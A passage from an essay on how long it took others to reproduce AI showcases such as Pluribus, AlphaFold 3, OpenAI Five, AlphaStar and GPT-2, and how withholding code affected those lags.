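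An Elo rating does not reveal such a weakness, because the games behind it rarely include an opponent looking for one. Two programs with the same rating can therefore differ greatly in how easily someone can defeat them. Nobody outside DeepMind can test whether AlphaGo had the same flaw, because DeepMind has not released it. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way as KataGo, so it probably had the flaw too.

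## What withholding code delayed for Pluribus and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published AlphaGo's method but not its code, and Tencent still matched the Seoul version within a year. In July 2019 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook published the method behind Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, but withheld the code to protect online poker. In May 2024 DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them, but withheld the code to protect a commercial interest. Imitators had detailed descriptions of Pluribus and AlphaFold 3, so their progress gives some idea of how much the missing code delayed them.

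### How Pluribus learned poker

Pluribus played no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up. There are four rounds of betting, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

Earlier programs for two-player poker aimed at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. When one player's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays its equilibrium strategy in a two-player game cannot lose on average. This guarantee fails with more players. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from everyone else. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each pick a different one can end up too close together. Brown and Sandholm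 therefore aimed to beat strong humans without a theoretical guarantee.

Like AlphaGo Zero, Pluribus learned only by playing against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, the program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, which was possible because it had access to every copy's strategy. It added the differences to a running total for each action, called the counterfactual regret, and made actions with higher totals more likely in future hands.

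Suppose a player folds, calls and raises with equal probability, and these actions would earn 0, 90 and 150 chips. The average is 80, so the regrets are −80, +10 and +70. The usual rule makes each action's probability proportional to its positive regret, so the player next calls one time in eight and raises seven times in eight. The opponents adjust the same way, so the values keep changing.

In the first part of training, Pluribus gave iteration t a weight of t, because the early, nearly random hands would otherwise distort the totals for a long time. After 100 iterations, the first counts for 1/5,050 of the total instead of 1/100.

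The full game has far too many situations to store, so the program considered between one and 14 bet sizes at a time and treated similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as identical. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, which they priced at about $144 of cloud computing, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Still, an imitator did not need expensive hardware. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019) attributes the low cost to better algorithms and says the older methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much compute.

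### Looking a few moves ahead

After the first round of betting, Pluribus replaced the blueprint with a finer strategy it computed during the hand. A poker program cannot stop its search at a position and estimate who is winning, as a chess program can, because the value of a position depends on how the players will act from there, which depends on what they have worked out about each other.

For example, if a rock-paper-scissors program assumes that its opponent will always choose at random, playing rock every time looks as good as any other plan, because every plan averages zero. But an opponent who notices will play paper and win every time.

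Pluribus let each player choose among four ways of continuing at the point where its search stopped. One was the blueprint, and the others were versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan did badly in the search because an opponent could switch to the continuation that exploited it. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on its actual cards, so that its bets did not give them away. It ran on two ordinary server processors and took about 20 seconds a hand.

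The main idea behind Pluribus was already public. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) had described a two-player version that ran on a 4-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier top programs.

### How strong Pluribus was

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five opponents at a time, drawn from 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million. It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, so the result is just under two standard errors from zero. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

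*Playing the Player* (2025) points out that Pluribus lost money before an adjustment for luck. The adjustment subtracts an estimate of what each situation was worth, so that good cards do not count as skill. It does not favour either side, and top professionals often lose money across 10,000 hands through bad luck, so the adjusted figure is the better measure.

In a further test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias lost 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands and Chris Ferguson lost 2.5. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world in this format, lost 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0, or roughly even. Pluribus was therefore stronger than most top professionals, but these results do not show that it was better than the best.

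### Why the code stayed private

Brown and Sandholm wrote that, because people play poker commercially, "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the main aim of withholding it was to spare the online poker industry devastating losses. Brown and Sandholm did publish pseudocode, a readable outline of a program's steps, for Pluribus's major components.

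Commercial licences also restricted the code. Most of Pluribus consisted of earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory, and two companies he had founded held exclusive licences to it. Strategic Machine applied the technology to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot applied it to defence and intelligence. The code might have stayed private even if online poker had not existed.

Facebook's announcement connected Pluribus's method to fraud prevention, cybersecurity and harmful content, and presented its low cost as evidence that small budgets could still produce leading research. Brown told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that the researchers would now "close the books on poker".

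### Poker bots before and after

The harm the researchers feared had begun years earlier. According to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024), Russian students built a program called "the brain" that beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in computer poker contests in 2012 and 2013. They used it to win money online, then let partners run it for a share of the winnings, and eventually sold it to anyone who would pay.

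Open copies of Pluribus made slow progress. One project, described in Ecosyste.ms' *Poker AI*, began in January 2020, six months after the Science paper, and received more than 1,300 stars from GitHub users. Its developers implemented self-play and real-time search, but as of their last update, in April 2023, the software supported only a 20-card deck. PokerBotAI's *Pluribus*, an undated attempt to turn the pseudocode into a tool for a live poker site, consists of five small updates and an untested solver.

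Two-player programs did better. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes a program whose blueprint took three to four days to compute on a 48-core workstation. It used ideas from Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program that had beaten professionals at two-player poker in 2017. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that in 2022 a commercial program from the training site GTO Wizard beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. But two-player poker is an easier problem, and beating Slumbot is not the same as beating a panel of professionals, so neither program counts as a reproduction of Pluribus.

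Language models have since offered a route to competent poker play that owes little to Pluribus. In September 2025, *SpinGPT* (2025) reported that even the best language models could not play competently from instructions alone. By May 2026, *PokerSkill* (2026) had brought them within the range of specialised programs at two-player poker by giving them a structured set of written poker rules, with no extra training.

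Cheating also continued. In September 2020 the site GGPoker banned 40 accounts for using real-time assistance, meaning software that advises a player during a hand, and confiscated $1,175,305 from 13 of them (*GGPoker bans 40 accounts for using Real Time Assistance*, 2020). A month earlier, a high-stakes player's housemates had accused him of using a "dream machine", a database of thousands of hands solved in advance, which does not require Pluribus's search. In June 2025 a player said he had identified more than 130 suspected bots on a single site over four months (Brzozowski, *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy*, 2025).

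None of these cases traces back to Pluribus. Strong software reached online poker even though the Pluribus code was withheld. The cases don't show whether releasing the code would have made cheating worse, but a free, champion-level six-player program that ran on two processors could well have brought in many more cheats. More than seven years after Pluribus, no independent group appears to have published a six-player program with a comparable record against professionals.

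### AlphaFold 2 and its release

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because positions that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein.

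DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2 in November 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other team. DeepMind published the full method, code and trained parameters seven and a half months later, in July 2021, and allowed commercial use of the parameters from January 2022.

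David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold from the outline that DeepMind had presented at the contest, and described it in June 2021, before DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code. It was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it, so the OpenFold team, led from Columbia University, wrote its own training code and in 2022 released a retrained model of about the same accuracy.

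### AlphaFold 3 and the protest

AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA, ions and the small molecules that make up most drugs. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure. *A Review of Current Computational Tools for Peptide–Protein Docking* reports an accuracy gain over earlier models of about 10 percent for interactions between proteins in general, and up to a doubling for certain kinds.

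When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, researchers could use the program only through DeepMind's website, which limited daily use and banned commercial use. The Fraser Lab, a structural biology group, complained that the site accepted only 20 natural small molecules and ions, too few to reproduce even the paper's own figures.

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, joined other scientists in a letter of protest. They wrote that he had repeatedly asked for the code during the review and never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Critics accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought a journal paper should let others check and build on its results.

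DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the model to develop drugs, and DeepMind said the website struck the right balance between access for research and its business interests. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give a different reason, the risk of biological misuse. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, called this concern understandable but noted that DeepMind had never explicitly given it as the reason.

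DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024, though drug companies still could not use the program. Anyone could download the software for non-commercial use, but only academics could obtain the trained parameters, and only on request, according to Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

### The open alternatives

Two months before the release, the startup Chai Discovery had published Chai-1, a model of the same general design. Others followed.

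| Model | Developer | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3, website only | DeepMind | May 2024 | Non-commercial, with daily limits |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Downloads non-commercial at first, later open to companies |
| AlphaFold 3, code | DeepMind | November 2024 | Non-commercial, with parameters for academics on request |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | MIT licence, commercial use allowed |
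| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | Apache 2.0 licence, commercial use allowed |
| Boltz-2 | Researchers at MIT and partners | June 2025 | MIT licence, commercial use allowed |

How well the copies match AlphaFold 3 depends on the test. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, written by the model's developers, compares Boltz-1 with Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 on targets from the 2022 CASP contest and on the developers' own test set. It reports similar results for all three, with the differences on interactions between proteins, and between proteins and small molecules, mostly within the margin of error. AlphaFold 3 had a slight edge overall, probably because it handled RNA and DNA better. It also did better on checks for physically implausible structures, which 58 percent of its predictions passed, compared with 43 percent for Boltz-1 and about 27 percent for Chai-1. A modified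 version of Boltz-1, Boltz-1x, passed 97 percent.

Antibodies are harder because the part that grips the target varies so much from one antibody to the next. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* gave each model 20 runs per target and found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1, on antibodies and on the receptors that immune cells use to recognise infected cells. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 also placed 47.9 percent of antibodies acceptably on another shared test, FoldBench, well ahead of the others.

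Reviewers disagree about whether Boltz-2 outperforms AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below AlphaFold 3, while *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* rates it notably better, especially on antibodies. The first view fits better with AlphaFold 3's clear lead over Boltz-1 in the direct tests, though Boltz-2 may have closed most of the gap.

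### The lag with code and without it

Chai-1 followed AlphaFold 3 after four months, and Boltz-1, which companies could download and use freely, followed after six. The lag on antibodies was at least 13 months. Copies of AlphaFold 2 took longer to appear, even though DeepMind released its code. The less accurate RoseTTAFold came after about seven months, and OpenFold's retrained model after about a year and a half.

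Secrecy probably raised demand for copies of AlphaFold 3, though this does not mean that secrecy speeds up copying. Once AlphaFold 2 was free to download, few people needed another version, and OpenFold served mainly those who wanted to retrain or modify the model. AlphaFold 3's licence left drug companies needing an alternative, which gave startups and their investors a reason to build one.

Many more researchers also knew how to train such models in 2024 than in 2020, and they could start from the open code for AlphaFold 2, whose general approach AlphaFold 3 extends. DeepMind could not withhold the main training data, the Protein Data Bank, because it is a public archive that laboratories around the world have filled for decades. The AlphaFold 3 paper's long technical supplement described the model's components step by step. An ability that depended on private data, or whose developer published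 only results, would probably take longer to copy.

A better way to estimate the delay is to compare what happened with a full release in May 2024, which would have given drug companies AlphaFold 3 immediately. They waited about six months for a model that was nearly as good at most tasks, and longer for one that was as good with antibodies. Academics waited the same six months for DeepMind's code, but they could use the website in the meantime.

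A similar estimate for Pluribus is impossible, even though it was far cheaper to rebuild and needed no data. Researchers who copy AlphaFold 3 gain reputation, customers or investment by announcing it, but the owner of a strong poker bot earns money only while nobody knows about it. The lack of a public copy is therefore weak evidence that no copy exists. The makers of "the brain" spoke to Bloomberg's reporter more than ten years after their contest wins, and only because they had decided to build a public business.

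## OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the limits of interest in copying

In 2019, AI systems beat top players at two video games: OpenAI Five at Dota 2 and DeepMind's AlphaStar at StarCraft II. Several groups later built StarCraft II agents, but none fully matched AlphaStar's final version, and nobody seems to have rebuilt OpenAI Five. Secrecy may explain why nobody has published a copy of Pluribus, but it is a weaker explanation here because both companies published detailed papers.

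### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

In Dota 2, made by the American company Valve, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, or hero, and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

OpenAI Five was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controlled each hero. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, facing an older version in one game out of five. Because a game is won or lost only at the end, OpenAI also rewarded it for things like collecting gold and killing enemy heroes.

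The program had to weigh these rewards against ones that might come much later. OpenAI multiplied each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every 0.133-second step of delay. With γ at 0.998, a reward loses half its weight after 346 steps, or 46 seconds. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened this half-life to about five minutes and favoured longer plans.

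*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the compute used to train OpenAI Five at 770 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, two-thirds of the minimum that Rethink Priorities set for a model like GPT-3. OpenAI (2019) says the program played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months.

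On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, and it won 99.0 percent of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

These games used a restricted version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Handwritten rules determined which items the program bought. It also received the state of the game all at once as data, while a human has to look around the map. When OpenAI tried a pool of 25 heroes, the program's play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks of training.

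OpenAI had picked Dota 2 because it expected existing methods to fail at it. It said afterwards that a known method, run at a much larger scale, had been enough. The program had lost to professionals in August 2018, and OpenAI attributed the later victories to eight times more training compute.

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with the final code and settings. It used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the original's total, and won more than 98 percent of its games against the original. Much of the first run's compute had gone into training while the game and the code kept changing. The second agent does not count as a reproduction here, because OpenAI built it, but it shows that an imitator could have aimed to use much less compute.

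### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

In Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies that may include hundreds of units. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. As in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy loses to some other one, and players must scout to learn what the opponent is doing.

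AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. A program that then plays only itself can go in circles, learning to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat an older one. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe their solution, a "league" that kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents.

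The main agents played most often against the opponents they found hardest. Each opponent was chosen with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the third opponent in 71 percent of these games. The league also contained "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

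DeepMind demonstrated AlphaStar in two stages. *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, reported that the system beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Each agent had trained for up to 200 simulated years, using 16 of Google's TPU chips for 14 days. But every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map, TLO normally plays Zerg, and AlphaStar could see every unit visible to it without moving a camera. MaNa then beat a prototype that had to use the camera.

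The October version removed most of these advantages. It used a camera view, could take at most 22 actions every five seconds, and played all three races on four maps. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each. AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's official online system, and ranked above 99.8 percent of rated players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* noted that it had not yet reached the level of the very best humans. Vinyals and colleagues cautioned that anonymous games do not measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who could study it over many games.

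DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to show that general learning methods can cope with hidden information and with plans that take a long time to produce results. It named weather prediction and climate modelling as possible uses for these methods.

### Who caught up with AlphaStar

The Beijing company inspir.ai came closest to matching the January version. It began work on its agent, SCC, at about the time of DeepMind's announcement. *SCC*, a conference demonstration (Wang and Peng, 2019), described the agent as playing at a competitive human level. *SCC*, the full paper (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), reported 2–0 wins over two top professionals in a live event. Each agent had trained for 30 simulated years, compared with 200 for AlphaStar. The live wins put the lag at no more than 23 months for a demonstration restricted to one race, although four games are little evidence of strength.

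Tencent copied AlphaStar's method with less compute. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team used 144 Nvidia V100 GPUs and could learn from game data at only a thirtieth of DeepMind's speed. The team first reproduced AlphaStar's league as faithfully as it could, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring. The team had to add exploiters that specialised in particular strategies, along with a few handwritten rules about which units counter which. After 57 days the improved agent won 11 of 12 games against two players in the Grandmaster league, the highest on Battle.net. Tencent published the code and trained parameters, and the agent could run on a laptop with a modest graphics card. The open-source DI-star project also released a Zerg agent, which its developers describe as Grandmaster level.

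Tencent returned in 2023 with ROA-Star, which it trained to predict what the opponent was hiding and rewarded for scouting. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, notes that AlphaStar rarely scouted well in DeepMind's published games and lost to uncommon early attacks. ROA-Star won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals, one of them ranked second in the world among Protoss players. This was a harder test than AlphaStar's because most of the professionals played 20 games each and had time to adapt.

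| Agent | Steps learned from per second, main agent | What it played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | 50,000 | Three races, four maps, camera view | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| TStarBot-X, 2020 | About 6,700 | Zerg against Zerg, one map | 11–1 against two Grandmasters |
| SCC, 2020 | 800 | Terran | 4–0 against two professionals |
| ROA-Star, 2023 | 11,000 | Protoss against Protoss | 35–30 against four professionals |

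Huang and colleagues claimed that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less computing than DeepMind's AlphaStar, but their own comparison shows a smaller difference per agent. Each ROA-Star agent learned from about a fifth as many steps per second as an AlphaStar agent and used slightly more processor cores. Any larger reduction must come from training fewer agents or training them for less time.

None of these agents played all three races on Battle.net under AlphaStar's October limits, so that result has no published reproduction. DeepMind itself turned to learning from recorded games without playing new ones in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which the *'AlphaStar' directory* lists as follow-up work. This avoids the computation needed to simulate games, but imitating human games had put AlphaStar above only 84 percent of players before league training improved it.

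Recent work with language models starts from a much lower level. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) tested a small open-weight model against the game's built-in opponents, and *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) did the same with GPT-4o. In September 2026, *JEV-Star* reported that an agent with GPT-6 as its planner had won two games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. DeepMind put that opponent at about gold level, the third-lowest of seven leagues, and AlphaStar beat it in 95 percent of games before league training began.

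### Why nobody rebuilt OpenAI Five

More than seven and a half years after OpenAI Five beat OG, no other group appears to have published an agent that plays Dota 2 at that level, even with the restricted set of heroes.

High cost kept small groups out. AlphaStar's final training run used 384 TPUs for 44 days, and the low-budget agents in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) could compete with only some of StarCraft II's built-in opponents. But cost does not explain why large companies stayed away. TStarBot-X took about 22 GPU-years, less than a third of what Facebook used for its Go program ELF OpenGo. If chips followed the usual two-year doubling, hardware improvements alone should have made OpenAI's second, less expensive run about 13 times cheaper to repeat than in 2019. The saving would be smaller for the CPUs that run the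 game, and OpenAI was already using 128,000 CPU cores in 2018.

The game companies' cooperation helps explain the difference between the two games. In 2017 Blizzard released a research version of StarCraft II, a programming interface and a large collection of recorded games (*StarCraft II*, 2017), so imitators could start from human play, as AlphaStar had. Valve offered an interface for bots, but OpenAI Five learned without human games, and Valve changed Dota 2 about every two weeks. OpenAI modified its network more than twenty times to keep up with changes to the game and its own code, and a copy would need similar upkeep.

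Even in StarCraft II, the best test of an agent was on Battle.net, which Blizzard controlled. Han and colleagues could not place their agent there without Blizzard's permission, and inspir.ai had no access either. This made it harder to prove that an agent had matched AlphaStar, but it did not prevent anyone from building one.

A finished bot also had little commercial value. Human players were curious: 39,356 people took part in OpenAI's four days of public games, and dozens of professionals had practised against its earlier one-on-one bot. Similar interest among Go players led to Leela Zero and KataGo, but a volunteer's computer can play Go games with little computation, and the rules do not change frequently. Companies and governments that might pay for the underlying methods did not need a Dota 2 champion. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), for instance, reviewed OpenAI Five and AlphaStar for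 what they might offer military simulations.

Researchers had little reason to simply repeat the work. OpenAI retired Five as a competitor two days after the match, so a rebuilt agent could not play it. The StarCraft II teams could publish because they offered something new, such as lower compute or better scouting, and a plain copy would have been hard to publish. Other researchers applied self-play to smaller games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that ranked first among 14,616 players of a simpler online strategy game.

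The lack of a buyer probably matters most, because it makes the other obstacles harder to overcome. A company that expected to profit from a Dota 2 champion could have paid for the compute, negotiated with Valve and hired researchers who had lost interest. This is a judgement, since all four explanations apply to Dota 2 and no case isolates one of them.

The cost model's formula, lag = T × log2(R), can account for demand if R is the ratio of the pioneer's spending to what a follower is willing to spend, rather than what it could afford. If costs halve every six months, a rich company willing to spend only a ten-thousandth as much as the pioneer would wait about 80 months. A company unwilling to spend anything would never match the result, however far costs fell.

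### What lists of quick copies leave out

OpenAI Five was famous, but there is no date on which another group matched it, so publicity does not guarantee imitation. The missing date also makes it easy to omit from a list of lags. Four of the lags given earlier average 6.6 months: 8.5 months for Tencent to match AlphaGo, 7 for Gopher after GPT-3, about 7 for RoseTTAFold after AlphaFold 2 and 4 for Chai-1 after AlphaFold 3.

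A fair list would also include showcases with no known reproduction and record how long each has gone without one. That is at least 91 months for OpenAI Five and 88 for Pluribus, though someone may have reproduced Pluribus privately. Adding both raises the average lag to at least 34 months, and it will keep rising until someone publishes a match. The median rises only from 7 months to just under 8. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a typical lag, but they show how much the average depends on whether the list includes abilities that nobody has bothered to copy.

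## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the withholding of language models

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, two months before its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, beat OG. It held back the largest version for nine months because it feared misuse. Several groups rebuilt GPT-2, though nobody rebuilt OpenAI Five. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor, without releasing its parameters. GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars to train and GPT-3 cost millions, which probably affected how quickly others matched each model more than anything OpenAI withheld.

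### Why a bigger language model was news

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The usual measure of its skill is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i)

Here n is the number of words in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words.

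OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. With 1.5 billion parameters, it had more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much training text as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, but web pages contain examples of summarising, translating and answering questions, so it gained some skill at those tasks too. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 set records on several tests of text prediction but was far behind specialised systems at tasks such as translation. It needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

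Most of the improvement came from scale, since GPT-2 was simply a larger version of GPT. Anyone who could pay for a bigger training run could therefore hope for a better model, and OpenAI expected the gains to continue.

### The staged release

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training code and the dataset.

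OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It wanted AI researchers to debate what they should publish, as biologists and computer-security specialists already did. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, describes the time as meant for testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt. The announcement ended by inviting people who were excited about language models to apply for jobs at OpenAI.

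In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2 while outside partners studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four versions.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
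| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is fair for a single step, but if a developer applies it repeatedly, small increases can add up to a large one without any step looking risky. The score rose by 0.19 in the last step and by 0.84 over the last two steps combined.

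### The charge that it was publicity

Many researchers thought OpenAI was mainly seeking attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the move a publicity stunt.

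OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 gave the critics some evidence. The Next Web reported that the company had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, so a wave of stories about a dangerous AI appeared on the same day. Embargoes are normal for companies, but OpenAI had also given some news outlets a demonstration version of a model that most researchers could not examine.

In an essay that Zeus News reproduced, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton accepted that OpenAI's fears might be sincere. He had worried about fake text since 2015, when he trained a model to fabricate product reviews. But he thought withholding GPT-2 achieved nothing, because any of dozens of strong laboratories might produce a similar advance within a month or two. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had expected others to copy the model and only wanted some time before they did. Lipton replied that a publicity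 stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

The two motives are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. But the publicity had a practical drawback. As with GPT-3 later, it probably encouraged imitation, because every capable group learned that the result was worth having.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or say how closely their models matched the original. That month Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.

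Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, followed GPT-2's published design but did not match its performance. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about a week on a rented cluster of Google's AI chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. *Addendum* reports that his model had a perplexity, where lower is better, of 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. On text from Wikipedia it scored 43.79, compared with 18.67. Leahy blamed differences in his training setup and settings, some of which OpenAI had not described. He believed he had found the problems and could fix them easily, but after discussing it with others he decided neither to continue nor to release the model.

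Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had better results. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that neither had worked on language modelling before. They started from the code for Grover, a similar model by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. To split text into pieces, they used the program that OpenAI had released with its small models.

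OpenAI had not released its dataset, but it had explained that it collected pages from Reddit links that users of the discussion site had rated well. The students did the same with a public archive of Reddit posts. They removed duplicates, very short documents and pages not in English, and left out Wikipedia because several tests use it. They tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers about details, without success.

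They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They made this comparison themselves, and perplexity does not fully measure how convincing a long passage sounds. They released the parameters publicly in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before OpenAI released the full version.

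The Brown graduate students' dataset stayed in use longer than their model. It was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### What OpenAI found out about misuse

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. This is only modest reassurance, because spammers don't announce their tools and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

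OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave versions of the model extra training on four kinds of extremist writing, including jihadist and white supremacist texts, and the models then produced propaganda in each style. In the Cornell work, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a real propagandist would.

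Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but at that accuracy most flagged posts could still be human-written if machine-written text were rare. Suppose one post in 100 on a website is machine-written and the detector is right 95 percent of the time for both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people would have written about five out of six flagged posts. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system might need, only about one flagged post in eleven would be a mistake.

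### What a GPT-2 costs now

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has published training programs that anyone can run on rented chips. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported that one of them could train the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20.

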